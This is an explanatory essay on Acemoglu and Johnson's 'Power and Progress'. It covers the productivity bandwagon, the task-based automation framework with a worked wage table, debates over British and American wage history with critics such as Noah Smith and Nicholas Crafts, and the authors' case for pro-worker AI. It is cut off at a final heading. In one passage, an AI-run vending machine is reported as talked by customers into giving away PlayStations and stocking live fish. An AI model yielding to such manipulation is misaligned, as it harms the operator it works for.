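# Power and Progress and the MIT program for pro-worker AI

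## The book's argument: when new technology raises wages

In *Power and Progress* (PublicAffairs, May 2023), the MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson ask why some new technologies have raised most people's living standards while others have enriched only a few. Acemoglu studies institutions, growth and labor markets. Johnson teaches at MIT's Sloan School of Management and was once chief economist of the International Monetary Fund. They shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics with James Robinson for earlier research on how institutions arise and affect prosperity. Acemoglu, Johnson and the labor economist David Autor direct MIT's Shaping the Future of Work Initiative, a research group that developed alongside the book. Its website includes Acemoglu and Johnson's glossary and their answers to readers' questions.

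Acemoglu and Johnson accept that people today live far better than their ancestors did, in large part because of science and technology, but they argue that these gains were not automatic. In their prologue, they write that prosperity spread only when people pushed both the direction of technology and the division of its gains away from arrangements that served a narrow elite. Acemoglu gave two conditions for this in a talk summarized by Markus Academy (2023), a Princeton webinar series. Technology has to develop in a way that makes workers more productive, and institutions and prevailing ideas have to give workers a chance to benefit from that productivity.

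### The productivity bandwagon and where it fails

The view they are arguing against runs like this. A new machine lets a firm produce more with each worker. Its costs fall, so it can sell more at a profit, and it expands. To expand it needs more people. Other firms are in the same position, they compete for the same workers, and wages go up. Acemoglu and Johnson call the belief that this chain always holds the "productivity bandwagon". (The business school's own definition page, MIT Sloan's *What is a productivity bandwagon?*, uses the phrase for the happy outcome itself. In the book it names the mistaken belief that the outcome is guaranteed.)

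The bandwagon argument is weakest at the step from expansion to hiring. An employer deciding whether to hire looks at marginal productivity, the extra output one more worker would bring, and average output per worker is a poor guide to it. Suppose 100 people in a packing hall pack 1,000 crates a day. The owner installs a machine line, keeps 20 people to mind it, and still ships 1,000 crates. Output per worker has risen from 10 crates to 50. But the line sets the pace, so a twenty-first person would add almost nothing, and the owner has no reason to hire one, let alone offer higher pay to attract one. According to slides from a 2022 lecture at UNU-WIDER, the United Nations University's institute for development economics, the most important reason the bandwagon fails is that automation raises average productivity while marginal productivity may fall, or rise much less.

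Economists still have reasons to expect the two to move together. In the Cobb-Douglas function, a common textbook formula for production, output is Y = A·K^a·L^(1−a), where K is capital, L is labor, A is the level of technology and a is a number between 0 and 1. The extra output from one more unit of labor is then (1−a)·Y/L, a fixed fraction of output per worker. If A rises by 10%, both rise by 10%. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning From Ricardo and Thompson*, which restates the book's framework for economists, accept the algebra but point out that the formula assumes this fixed proportion. Automation also moves tasks from labor to capital, which in this notation amounts to a higher a, so Y/L can rise while the fraction 1−a falls.

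They grant a further important exception in a footnote. If production has constant returns to scale, and firms can keep acquiring machines without capital becoming more expensive, wages rise with productivity. Competition prevents firms from keeping the savings from a better technique as profit, and the price of capital is fixed by assumption, so the gains go to wages. How closely a real economy fits these conditions depends largely on the period considered, since the supply of capital can grow much more over thirty years than over three. The claim that automation can lower wages is therefore strongest for the medium run and for particular groups of workers, and weaker for the average wage in the very long run.

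Wages can also fail to rise when marginal productivity does, because employers may keep the gain. Acemoglu and Johnson note that in models where firms and workers bargain over pay, firms keep most of the benefit of a new technology when workers have weak bargaining power. Some technologies weaken workers directly. Closer monitoring, for example, lets an employer extract more effort without paying more. Where employers can use force, higher productivity can come with lower pay. In the book's starkest case, the cotton gin made the United States the world's largest cotton exporter and, as plantations spread, made slavery more brutal. The factory workers of early industrial Britain were free, but they had no political voice and no legal right to bargain collectively, which Acemoglu and Johnson treat as critical to explaining why these workers didn't share in the early gains.

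### Tasks, the labor share and a worked example

The book's argument rests on a way of describing production that Acemoglu developed over several years with the economist Pascual Restrepo, in which a job is a bundle of tasks. *Definitions for Key Terms Used in Power and Progress*, from the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative, gives the example of a supermarket, where the tasks include stocking shelves, tracking inventory, scheduling shifts and answering customers' questions. Machines usually take over individual tasks rather than a whole job at once, and whether labor as a whole gains or loses depends on what happens to the full set of tasks.

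Automation displaces labor by moving tasks from people to machines. New tasks have the opposite effect because they require human skill and give labor a central role in production again. In *Rebalancing AI*, Acemoglu and Johnson (2023) cite the car industry from the 1910s on, where assembly lines came with new design, technical, machine-operating and clerical work. They also list occupations that did not exist eighty years ago, including network engineers and MRI radiologists.

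Automation also affects workers indirectly, by making production cheaper. If a product's price falls enough, people buy much more of it, and the firm hires for the tasks it has not automated. Its suppliers and customers may hire too. The mechanization of cotton spinning in the late eighteenth century made yarn so cheap and plentiful that hand weaving boomed. This effect depends on how strongly demand responds to price, and the theory does not guarantee a large enough response.

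A piece of accounting ties these effects together. The labor share is total wages divided by total output. Divide both by the number of workers, rearrange, and you get:

wage = labor share × output per worker

This is true by definition, so it doesn't explain why wages change, but it shows that an explanation has to account for both output per worker and the labor share. Suppose output per worker is $100,000 and the labor share is 60%, which makes the average wage $60,000. Automation then raises output per worker by 10%, to $110,000, and cuts the labor share to 54%. The average wage falls by 1%, to $59,400. With the labor share at 54%, output per worker would have to rise by about 11.1% to keep the average wage at $60,000.

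The table puts that case beside some others. All the figures are invented for illustration.

| Case | Output per worker | Labor share | Average wage | Change in wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $100,000 | 60% | $60,000 | |
| Automation, moderate productivity gain | $110,000 | 54% | $59,400 | −1% |
| Automation, small productivity gain | $102,000 | 54% | $55,080 | −8.2% |
| Automation, large productivity gain | $130,000 | 54% | $70,200 | +17% |
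| New tasks for workers | $110,000 | 62% | $68,200 | +13.7% |

In the three automation rows, workers' share of the total falls by the same amount, but the total grows by different amounts. The row with the small gain is what Acemoglu and Johnson call so-so automation. Their standard example is the self-checkout kiosk, which moves the scanning from a paid cashier to an unpaid customer without making checkout much more efficient. The store saves a wage, but hardly anything becomes cheap enough to create work elsewhere. The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative also cites automated customer support, which often frustrates customers. Early car manufacturing belongs near the other end. It automated a lot, but it raised productivity so much that the oil, steel and chemical industries and a range of new services expanded around it.

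So the authors' complaint is specifically about automation that is only just good enough for firms to adopt. Highly productive automation can raise wages even without new tasks, though capital will usually take most of the gain. The identity gives only the average wage of people in work. It does not show whether some of them lost badly while others gained, or what happened to those who stopped working. It also works best in hindsight. A fall in the labor share after a technology arrives is a sign of automation, but an inventor or a minister deciding what to fund doesn't have that number yet.

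### Who chooses the direction

Acemoglu and Johnson insist that a society can choose which row of the table it ends up in. Caprettini (2023), in his review *D. Acemoglu and S. Johnson, Power and Progress*, compares society to a car. Enthusiasts for technology and the machine-breakers who opposed it both assume that the car has an accelerator and a brake but a locked steering wheel, while Acemoglu and Johnson think it can be steered. The same body of knowledge can go into a tool that replaces a skilled worker or one that helps that worker do more, and which gets built depends on what people pay for, reward and admire. The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative's *Frequently Asked Questions about Power and Progress* gives renewable energy, whose cost has fallen dramatically in recent decades, as an example of a technology that was redirected on purpose.

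Renewables show that societies can steer technology when the goal is easy to measure. The example is less helpful for labor, because measuring whether a technology helps workers is harder than measuring carbon. Caprettini thinks the idea of several possible paths is probably true, but he notes that the book mostly covers the paths societies took and gives much less space to the ones they passed up, which readers would want to see.

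In Caprettini's reading, a fairly small group of people, rather than society as a whole, usually steers technology within limits set by institutions. The group consists of scientists and inventors, executives, politicians, journalists and sometimes union leaders. They are guided by a "vision", a picture of which problems matter and what a good solution looks like. Visions tend to fit the interests of those who hold them. When one group's vision crowds out the others, Acemoglu and Johnson speak of a "vision oligarchy", whose most successful members sincerely present what suits them as good for everybody.

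Their cautionary example is Ferdinand de Lesseps, the French promoter behind the Suez Canal. Suez made him a celebrity and helped him win backing for a canal across Panama on the same plan, at sea level and without locks. But Panama, unlike the flat desert at Suez, had hills, torrential rain and, at the time, yellow fever and malaria. The French project collapsed, and the authors' slide deck for talks on the book, also called *Power and Progress* (2023), puts the dead at 22,000.

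In a long and hostile *Book review* on his blog Noahpinion in early 2024, the economics writer Noah Smith argues that the Panama Canal is a poor example, since it has made Panama much richer than its neighbors. But the United States opened that canal in 1914, and it has locks. This tends to support the book's account of de Lesseps, whose reputation led people to accept a bad design they should have stopped. Smith is more convincing when he says that the horrors came from building the canal. The story is about overconfidence and has little to do with how the gains from a working technology get divided.

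### Power, persuasion and countervailing power

A vision needs power behind it, which Acemoglu and Johnson define as the ability of a person or group to achieve its goals, stated or unstated. Sometimes that power is coercive, as when medieval lords took the surplus that better plows and mills produced, and slaveholders took what the cotton gin produced. In modern democracies, Acemoglu and Johnson argue, power more often means persuasion, including the ability to decide what gets discussed.

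Some people are much better placed to persuade than others. The political scientist Henry Farrell, who defended the book against Smith in *Dr. Pangloss's Panopticon* (2024), quotes its key sentence on this: "Economic and political institutions shape who has the best opportunities to persuade others." A president can put a subject on the agenda. Wealthy people can buy access to politicians and journalists. Networks also give people influence, as when officials who used to work on Wall Street hear the views of former colleagues there. And people tend to listen to those who already seem successful.

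These advantages reinforce themselves, because people who are heard gain status and money, which bring them a larger audience. The effect is stronger with technology, since the choice of which tools to build also determines who gets rich from them, and therefore who has the most influence over the next choice. An early lead can become entrenched this way even if nobody plans it.

The remedy is countervailing power, a phrase Farrell traces to the economist John Kenneth Galbraith. It means organized groups (unions, civil society and elected governments) strong enough to push back. Global Policy Journal's *Book Review* describes the final chapter's strategy as three steps. First, people have to change the prevailing story about technology, as environmentalists did with pollution over fifty years. Second, they have to build organizations, above all of workers. The third step is policy, such as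 taxes, regulation and public leadership of research. Loungani (2023), in *Live Long and Prosper*, a review for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, reports that the authors single out worker organization as the most important of more than a dozen proposals.

If the winners from technology also control the conversation about it, it is hard to see where opposition would come from. The Global Policy Journal reviewer, who liked the chapter, still found it "a bit thin on the politics". For the nineteenth century, Acemoglu and Johnson take their answer from the radical writer John Thelwall, who saw that the factory itself brought workers together. "Every large workshop and manufactory is a sort of political society", he wrote, and no act of parliament could silence it. Software does not obviously bring workers together, and people who work alone under an app may never meet. Acemoglu and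 Johnson say that wresting control from a narrow elite may be harder now than it was then.

### Is "power" just a name for whoever won?

Smith's sharpest criticism is of how the book defines power. The book gives the example of two people who want the same loaf of bread, and says power determines who gets it. Smith objects that whoever gets the bread then had the power by definition, so no evidence could show that something else was responsible. He also says he is bewildered that the book groups winning an argument in an open society with slavery and feudalism. According to Smith, the book has no theory of why the technologists' ideas won and attributes their success to luck.

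Smith is right that the loaf of bread is a bad definition of power, but the account of who gets heard doesn't depend on it. Researchers can observe votes, wealth, legal rights and connections before anyone knows how a dispute will end. Fewer than one in ten British men could vote before 1832, for example, and that was a fact about power whatever then happened to wages. Acemoglu (2025), in his *Nobel Lecture*, sets out the sequence more carefully than the book does. Political institutions give some groups formal power. The distribution of resources gives some groups informal power, through their capacity to organize, lobby or threaten. Together these determine economic rules, which determine who has resources in the next period. Because the causes come before the effects, the claim could turn out to be false, for example, if a poor and disorganized group kept winning.

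Farrell also cites some direct evidence, which the book mentions too. The economists Elliott Ash, Daniel Chen and Suresh Naidu studied American judges who attended seminars in free-market economics, held at pleasant resorts and funded by conservative foundations. The judges' later decisions shifted measurably, as did those of colleagues who worked with them. The researchers could trace the effect of this persuasion without defining persuasion by its success.

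In *The poverty of anti-tech thought*, his 2026 reply to Farrell, Smith accepts that rich people buying influence is a reasonable worry, and that wealth and influence might reinforce each other. But he rejects the wider claim that all persuasion is power. He quotes a passage in which the authors say that some ideas spread because they are simple and ring true, and that quite a bit of the process is random. Smith argues that calling it power when a blogger with no money or position persuades people makes the word meaningless. "The iPhone was the only argument Steve Jobs really needed," he writes; in his view, Americans took to the big technology companies mainly because they liked the products.

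People can like a phone without agreeing to how its maker treats warehouse staff or lobbies on labor law, so this objection doesn't settle the book's concern. But it does expose a gap that Caprettini, a much friendlier reader, also found. A theory built on elite influence does little to explain why ideas without powerful backers sometimes catch on, or why marginal ideas eventually prevail. This gap matters especially for Acemoglu and Johnson because their own remedy begins with a marginal idea prevailing.

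The best reason for Power and Progress to put slavery and persuasion under one heading is that coercion and persuasion can both decide whose purposes a machine serves. But the book would lose little by separating them, since people talked into a bad bargain can still be talked out of it, while enslaved people cannot argue their way to freedom. Its remedies already make this distinction. The vote and the right to organize protect people against force, and a wider range of voices helps prevent one group's story from becoming the only one people hear.

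## The historical evidence and its critics

Acemoglu and Johnson test their argument against about a thousand years of history. For each period, they ask what happened to wages, what kind of technology arrived and who held power.

### Medieval farming

Between about 1000 and 1300, English farmers gained better plows, crop rotations and mills, yet most peasants stayed poor. Lords and the church could demand unpaid labor and make peasants pay to use the lord's mill, so they took much of the extra output. But the population also more than doubled, and having more people to feed from the same land would have kept peasants poor even if lords had taken less.

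After the Black Death of 1348 killed a third or more of the population, wages rose, although a law of 1351 tried to freeze them. The rise could reflect peasants' stronger bargaining position, or simply a shortage of workers. The wage record is also uncertain. *Unreal wages* (Humphries and Weisdorf 2019) used the pay of workers hired by the year, and concluded that estimates based on day wages overstate medieval incomes and understate those of the Industrial Revolution.

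### British textiles to about 1840

The data for cotton are much better. In the early 1700s, spinning 100 pounds of cotton into yarn took over 50,000 hours of work. By about 1795, Acemoglu and Johnson report in *Learning From Ricardo and Thompson*, machines had cut that to 300 hours. Hand spinners lost their work, but many took up hand weaving, which was booming and which families could learn easily and do at home. In the trade's golden age, from about 1780 to 1800, weavers reputedly earned 40 shillings for a four-day week.

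Then the power loom moved weaving into factories, and handloom weavers' pay collapsed. Estimates of the fall range from 25% to two-thirds or more, mostly because they measure different things. The wage figures below are in old pence (d), 240 to the pound, and come from series the statistician George Henry Wood compiled in 1910. The food figures come from an 1835 parliamentary committee, which averaged the amounts of flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat that a week's income would buy.

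| Measure | Start | End | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handloom weaver's weekly wage, 1806–1820 | 240d | 99d | −59% |
| Handloom weaver's weekly wage, 1806–1830 | 240d | 75d | −69% |
| Food a weaver's weekly income would buy, 1797–1804 to 1818–1825 | 281 lb | 103 lb | −63% |
| Cotton factory worker's weekly wage, 1806–1820 | 121d | 124d | +2% |
| Average weekly wage, all cotton workers, 1806–1820 | 200d | 108d | −46% |

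Adjusted for prices, weavers' earnings fell by more than half between 1806 and 1820, to about a quarter of their golden-age level. "Two-thirds" fairly describes the food measure, or the fall in money wages up to 1830. Weavers also worked longer hours as rates fell, so their hourly pay dropped further.

Acemoglu and Johnson write that by 1820 weavers earned over 25% less than factory workers, and the MIT Stone Center's summary for general readers, *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work* (2026), repeats the figure. This looks like a slip. On the paper's own numbers, weavers earned 99d and factory workers 124d, which is about 20% less for weavers, or 25% more for factory workers.

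It is less clear how much of the collapse the power loom caused. In 1813 Britain had about 2,400 power looms and 212,000 handloom weavers. Yet near Colne, in Lancashire, a weaving family's weekly earnings fell from 52 shillings in 1814 to under 27 in 1816. That looks more like the effect of the slump after the wars with France on a trade that almost anyone could enter. The number of handloom weavers rose by 30% between 1806 and 1820, even as their pay fell. Power looms mattered more later. By the mid-1820s one could work seven and a half times as fast as a handloom, and by 1833 Britain had 100,000 power looms.

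Weavers had few other jobs to turn to. In 1820 factories employed only about 11,000 people in weaving, and no other industry near Lancashire was booming. Some weavers also turned down better-paid factory jobs because they would have lost control of their working day. The historian E. P. Thompson, who is named in the paper's title alongside the economist David Ricardo, considered this loss of independence central to how factories affected workers.

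The law stopped workers from bargaining together, but the government let factory owners agree not to hire people who had quit other local employers. In August 1819 perhaps 60,000 people gathered in Manchester to support political reform. The authorities broke up the meeting by force, in what became known as the Peterloo Massacre.

In 1819 Ricardo told Parliament that machinery did not lessen the demand for labor, but in 1821 he added a chapter to his *Principles* conceding that it could. Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers' distress probably influenced him, though nobody has found a particular turning point. The economic historian Joel Mokyr and his colleagues read the chapter more hopefully and think Ricardo still expected demand for labor to recover in the long run. Working people hardly needed Ricardo's theory to see that machinery could reduce the demand for their labor. The science-policy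 scholar Daniel Sarewitz (2024) quotes a remark on the Luddites' times, "Everybody saw this happening", and then observes that Acemoglu and Johnson spend hundreds of pages on the subject.

In his Noahpinion review, Smith objects that China and Bangladesh later industrialized with descendants of the same textile machines, and their wages soared. But most jobs in a garment factory are in sewing, which people still do at individual machines, so those industries hired huge numbers of people. And if pay fell in one country and rose in another with similar machines, the machines alone can't determine what happens to pay, as Acemoglu and Johnson argue.

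### Unshared growth, or very little growth?

The weavers' ruin doesn't show what happened to British workers in general. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, attributes the slow growth of British wages mostly to slow productivity growth. He finds that real earnings rose by 11.6% and output per worker by 15.9% between 1770 and 1820. Workers missed out on part of the productivity gain, but both increases were tiny for a fifty-year period.

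The famous inventions affected only a small part of the economy. Even in 1851, textiles, metals and machine-making together employed 13.4% of workers, and steam power added almost nothing to productivity growth before 1830. Meanwhile, population growth tripled from about 0.36% a year to 1.13%. Using earlier estimates of how population affected pay, Crafts calculates that the extra people would once have cut real wages by about 25%, so by that standard even a small rise in wages was a good result.

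Crafts also disputes that labor's share of national income fell. Robert Allen, another economic historian, estimated in 2009 that it dropped from 55.8% in 1800 to 48.3% in 1820 and 44.4% in 1860. Crafts starts from the same 55.8% but gets 59.0% for 1820 and 60.2% for 1860.

The difference comes from the prices used to adjust wages. Allen used the cost of what workers bought, mostly food, while Crafts uses the price of what Britain produced, which rose less, or fell further, as cotton cloth became cheap. Allen's method is the right one for measuring living standards, but Crafts's is better for measuring how national income was divided, because employers pay wages out of what their products sell for. In Crafts's figures, the share going to profits did rise, from 17.2% in 1770 to 31.3% in 1860, but mainly because the share going to landowners as rent fell.

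Historians still disagree about how much real earnings rose between 1780 and 1840. Charles Feinstein estimates 12%, Humphries and Weisdorf 35%, and Gregory Clark 46.5%. Output per worker rose by about 38%. Much of the gap between Feinstein and Clark depends on the price of bread, which Clark inferred from the price of wheat. Acemoglu and Johnson prefer a cost-of-living index by Allen that uses recorded bread prices, which seems the sounder method. If Clark is right, though, earnings kept up with output per worker, and their account doesn't hold for the country as a whole. It would still hold for the weavers, who lost badly on either index.

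By Crafts's figures, national productivity barely rose in Britain before 1820, so the period is a poor test of the productivity bandwagon. His figures for the next twenty years are more puzzling, because output per worker rose by 24% and real earnings by only 14%. Crafts himself calls the effect of mechanization on some workers, above all the handloom weavers, "devastating".

Cotton also remains hard for optimists to explain. Productivity in the industry soared while the average wage roughly halved. Economists would not expect cotton workers to receive all of that gain, since competition passes much of it to customers through lower cloth prices. But optimists do expect displaced workers to find decent work elsewhere, and for a generation many weavers didn't.

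### Britain later in the nineteenth century

Wages then caught up. Crafts finds that real earnings grew by about 1% a year from 1830 to 1860, slightly faster than output per worker. Acemoglu and Johnson attribute this to both of their conditions. Railways and heavy industry created new kinds of jobs, and manufacturers hired more people for design, repair and clerical work. American methods, based on standardized parts, made unskilled workers more productive. Over the same decades, more men got the vote and unions became able to negotiate.

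The timing of the rise in pay fits a technological explanation better than a political one. Real earnings rose by 17% in the 1840s alone, but large numbers of working men got the vote only with the reforms of 1867 and 1884, and unions had no secure legal status until 1871. Political power may well explain why pay kept rising and why hours and conditions improved, but it less easily explains why pay began to rise.

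Smith calls the technological explanation a just-so story. He asks why the telegraph should count as good for workers when it created jobs for operators but also replaced messengers. He also asks how American machinery that helped unskilled people make high-quality goods differed from the British machines that let unskilled people make cloth. He suspects that Acemoglu and Johnson look at what happened to wages and then label the technology to match. His criticism is persuasive for the nineteenth century, because nobody has a full count of the tasks that each technology created and destroyed. Researchers have come closer to a full count for the United States since 1940.

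### The United States after 1945

From the late 1940s to the early 1970s, American output per hour roughly doubled, and so did ordinary workers' pay. Factories kept automating throughout. Acemoglu and Johnson attribute the rise in pay to the new work that appeared alongside the automation and to unions, which at their height included about a third of workers and could claim a share of the gains.

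David Autor, Caroline Chin, Anna Salomons and Bryan Seegmiller measured new work in *New Frontiers*, first circulated in 2022. They compared successive editions of the Census Bureau's index of job titles to identify new titles. They found that more than six in ten workers in 2018 held specialties that did not exist in 1940. Until 1980, new work was mostly in middle-paid factory and office jobs. Since then, it has been mostly in well-paid professions and, to a lesser extent, low-paid services.

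They also matched patents to occupations, separating inventions that extended what an occupation could produce from inventions that did its existing tasks. New job titles tended to appear where inventions extended an occupation's output. This method answers part of Smith's complaint because it doesn't use wages to decide which technologies were good for workers. But a new title is not necessarily a better job, and the count doesn't show whether the people who lost the old jobs got the new ones.

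The evidence on power is thinner, and some of the book's examples are poor. It praises Henry Ford for a more cooperative relationship with his workers, but Smith points out that Ford hired thugs to gun down union organizers. Even Farrell agrees with Smith about Ford. The book also praises Japanese companies for combining automation with new tasks. Smith replies that Japanese manufacturing wages have fallen since the early 1990s, while American ones stagnated. Japan had a long slump in those years, so the fall in wages is little evidence for or against the way its companies automated.

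Fast productivity growth could have produced the postwar raises by itself, as the bandwagon theory would predict. But the argument from unions and new middle-paid work better explains why incomes at the bottom grew about as fast as incomes at the top.

### The United States since about 1980

In American manufacturing, labor's share of value added fell from 74% in 1981 to 46% in 2016. Output per worker therefore had to rise by 61% just to keep the average factory wage where it was. Smith thinks the modest fall in labor's share of the whole economy came mostly from rising land values. Rising land values can't explain much of the fall in manufacturing, though import competition and the growth of dominant firms might.

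In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Acemoglu and Restrepo compared 722 local labor markets between 1990 and 2007 to isolate the effect of automation. Some areas had many workers in industries, such as carmaking, where robots were spreading fast. An American industry might buy robots because it was already in trouble, so the economists used the spread of robots in European countries to identify the part of American robot adoption that came from better technology.

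They estimated that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. The country added only about one robot per thousand workers in those years, so robots explain a small part of the stagnation in pay. By contrast, Larry Mishel and Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, noted that in the same research, investment in information technology had either no effect on jobs and wages or a positive one.

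Acemoglu and Restrepo looked at automation more broadly in *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality* (2022). They divided workers into 500 groups by education, age, sex, race and place of birth. For each group, they estimated how much of its work had been routine tasks in industries that then automated. The groups that lost more tasks had worse wage growth between 1980 and 2016. These task losses account for 50% to 70% of the change in the American wage structure. They estimated that automation lowered the real wages of men without a high school diploma by 8.8%.

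One of their measures infers automation from the fall in an industry's labor share, which can have other causes. But the result held when they used data on robots, machinery and software, and when they accounted for market power and the decline of unions.

Smith accepts that automation may have made pay more unequal but disputes that it made workers poorer on average. Once benefits are included, he writes, real hourly compensation has kept rising since 1973, though more slowly, which he blames on slower productivity growth. He adds that wage inequality has been flat since the early 2010s. Reason's *Power and Progress Is a Wrongheaded Critique of Tech Progress* points to a benefit that wage figures don't measure, which is that a writer with a word processor no longer needs a secretary or typist.

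Smith's evidence on robots comes from studies of individual companies. Michael Koch, Ilya Manuylov and Marcel Smolka found that Spanish manufacturers that adopted robots went on to employ substantially more people, and researchers found the same in Canada. A Finnish subsidy for advanced equipment also led companies to hire. Japanese nursing homes with robots had more staff, though the existing nurses worked fewer hours and earned less.

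But a company that automates can undercut its rivals, so the jobs it adds may only replace jobs lost at those rivals. Acemoglu and Restrepo, with Claire Lelarge, found that French manufacturers that bought robots grew while their competitors shrank, and total employment in the industry fell. Even the Spanish study found substantial job losses at companies without robots.

This reply doesn't apply to every study on Smith's list. Katja Mann and Lukas Püttmann studied local labor markets, where job losses at nearby rivals would show up, and still found that advances in automation generally raised employment. Economists therefore still disagree about whether automation has raised or lowered total employment, but the evidence that it hurt particular groups of workers is stronger.

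### Has anyone steered technology toward workers?

Even if Acemoglu and Johnson are right about what automation did, their remedy works only if people can choose a different kind of technology. Smith says the book contains no example of a union or government pushing a company onto a different technological path to benefit workers, so he sees no evidence that the "menu of technologies" exists.

Cotton spinning suggests that it does. Acemoglu and Johnson open their paper with two old quotations about rival machines. The spinning jenny, small enough for a cottage, multiplied what a spinner could produce, while the water-frame, a factory machine, replaced the spinner's skill. Spinners complained to Parliament around 1780 that the poor had the jennies and the rich had the patent machines. American manufacturers later chose differently from the British because skilled workers were scarce. In both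 cases, though, employers chose machines based on costs and profits, and nobody was directing the technology for the workers' sake.

The book's precedent for deliberate steering, clean energy, doesn't meet Smith's challenge either. Governments, including Germany's from 2000, paid for research and guaranteed high prices for renewable electricity, and solar panels became roughly 90% cheaper during the 2010s. But the aim was to cut emissions, and Acemoglu and Johnson acknowledge in the book that judging how digital technologies affect wages is "much harder".

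According to Power and Progress, unions' central demand in the 1960s was training, so that workers could operate the new machinery and benefit from it. Smith answers that this only helped workers catch up with the direction innovation had already taken. He is right that training didn't change what inventors made, but it could affect who ran the machines, since a factory can install the same machine with a retrained machinist or a newly hired technician. Nineteenth-century laws also affected who worked with the machines, by keeping young children out of the mills. So unions and governments have changed how employers use technology, but the book gives almost no evidence that they changed what inventors made.

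The dispute resumed in 2026, when Smith republished his review and Farrell answered. In his reply, Smith lists three posts by Farrell, two of which date from 2024: *Dr. Pangloss's Panopticon* and *Power: A Primer for Perplexed Economists*. Smith says the third, *Noah Smith's Review of Power and Progress is Very, Very Bad*, is mostly a repost of the first.

In that first post, Farrell expressly left the historical criticisms for Acemoglu and Johnson to answer. But he defends their sympathy for the Luddites, quoting a Glasgow weaver from the book who complained that economists cared more about the total amount of wealth than about "the manner of its diffusion". This defense explains why steering would matter, but Smith was asking whether anyone had done it.

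Smith is more receptive to the book's argument about surveillance, which he admits he hasn't thought about systematically, though he counts only three pages on digital surveillance in the book. He also predicts that public anger about AI and data centers will probably lead the government to "quasi-nationalize" the big AI companies in some way. Democratic pressure would then redirect a technology, much as Acemoglu and Johnson hope, but Smith fears that the anti-tech movement is pushing the country toward class resentment and decline.

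## How the authors read generative AI

*Power and Progress* came out in May 2023, only about six months after ChatGPT, so Acemoglu and Johnson based their view of AI mostly on the earlier history of computing. They argued that AI researchers had long tried to build machines that imitate people, that companies would mainly use such machines to replace workers, and that the productivity gains would often disappoint. They also expected the same tools to extend surveillance and weaken democratic debate. They have since applied this view to far more capable systems.

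### Machine usefulness

Acemoglu and Johnson trace the goal of imitating people to the mathematician Alan Turing, who in 1950 proposed testing a machine by whether its written answers could pass for a person's. They think this is a poor target because a machine can match a person at a task without doing it any better, and replacing the person with the machine is then only so-so automation.

Their alternative is "machine usefulness", which means judging machines by what they help people do. A useful machine might make workers better at their current tasks, create new tasks for them, give people better information, or connect them through new markets. In the Indian state of Kerala, for example, fishermen used mobile phones to find out where their catch would sell before they landed it.

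The computer scientist J.C.R. Licklider had a similar idea in 1960, when he hoped that "human brains and computing machines will be coupled together very tightly". In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) adopt this partnership as their goal and argue that it has only now become practical. Older software followed fixed rules, so it could automate routine work but was little help where workers had to use judgment. Modern AI learns from examples and can advise someone who is planning a lesson or treating a cancer patient.

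They also give a technical reason to prefer partnership. A tool that works alone has to be right almost every time. They cite an AI-run vending machine that customers talked into giving away PlayStations and stocking live fish. A tool that assists an expert, such as a stethoscope, can be wrong fairly often and still be useful, because the expert interprets the results. This argument depends on how often AI makes mistakes and how easily someone can catch them, so it gets weaker as the systems improve.

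### Surveillance and democracy

AI makes it easier to sort through vast amounts of data about people, which helps anyone who wants to watch them. The book's main example of government surveillance is China, where the authorities combine it with online censorship. In democracies, Acemoglu and Johnson put much of the blame on advertising. A social media company that sells advertising earns more the longer its users keep scrolling, and its algorithms end up promoting outrage and false stories because these hold attention well. This makes it harder for citizens to debate and organize, which is how Acemoglu and Johnson expect them to build countervailing power.

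Employers also use the technology to monitor workers. Acemoglu and colleagues describe Teleperformance, a call center company that used cameras in the homes of its workers in Colombia. Its software logged workers as "idle" if they didn't touch the keyboard or mouse for a set time, and sent managers screenshots of apparent infractions, such as eating at the desk.

The economist Tyler Cowen challenged the political argument in a July 2026 Conversations with Tyler interview, *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite*. He said that printing presses spread Marx and Lenin with terrible consequences, yet nobody concludes that governments should restrict books. Acemoglu answered that societies had adapted to print by the 1980s, while an algorithm can find one person's particular weakness and exploit it. He would let people say what they like but have platforms show posts in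 chronological order, from accounts that users have chosen. That would address the feeds the book mostly focuses on, but it would do little about chatbots, which have no feed to reorder.

Cowen also doubted that AI concentrates power, since many large American companies already use cheap open models, often Chinese ones, that are not far behind the best. Acemoglu conceded that competition might keep the developers of the big models from dominating, and put the chance at about 30%, a number he said he was making up. But he thinks training one model on all available data is a centralizing approach, and he would prefer more specialized models built on high-quality data.

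### Why the market leans toward automation

In their February 2026 paper, Acemoglu and colleagues give three main reasons why firms aren't already buying tools that help workers, despite the tools' apparent value. One reason is about managers, one is about developers, and one is about the beliefs of AI researchers.

Managers can gain by making well-paid workers replaceable, even when the replacement is inefficient. Suppose a firm pays a technician $40 an hour, and the best job she could get elsewhere pays $30. A machine that does the same work costs $35 an hour. The firm saves $5 an hour by installing it, but the economy loses $5 an hour because it now spends $35 on work that used to take $30 worth of labor. Acemoglu and colleagues cite research by Acemoglu and Restrepo that found firms do aim automation at jobs that pay more than workers could earn elsewhere. Managers in conflict with a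 union have another motive to automate, because it makes them less dependent on the union's members.

The leading AI companies have put their expertise into automation software for businesses, which they already know how to sell, and a tool that keeps workers central might compete with it. Start-ups often build on those companies' platforms and hope to sell to them, so they tend to build automation software too. Acemoglu and colleagues accept that the market might eventually correct this if tools for workers turned out to be more profitable.

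Their third reason is ideological. They describe the field as "gripped" by the goal of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that would match or exceed people at most economically valuable work. Someone who expects AGI within a few years has little reason to spend those years building tools for electricians. But that expectation is also a forecast about technology, and if it proves roughly correct, the developers who acted on it were not driven by ideology alone.

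Acemoglu and colleagues offer plausible causes for the tilt toward automation, but they acknowledge that the evidence for the tilt is thin. They write that "no authoritative estimates exist" and rely on "anecdotal evidence" that much current effort goes into automation and AGI. They call their view that firms are passing up tools that help workers an "informal assessment". They also mention a simpler explanation, that such tools may not work well enough or may earn less than the alternatives, and say only that they doubt this is the whole story.

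### The 2024 productivity forecast

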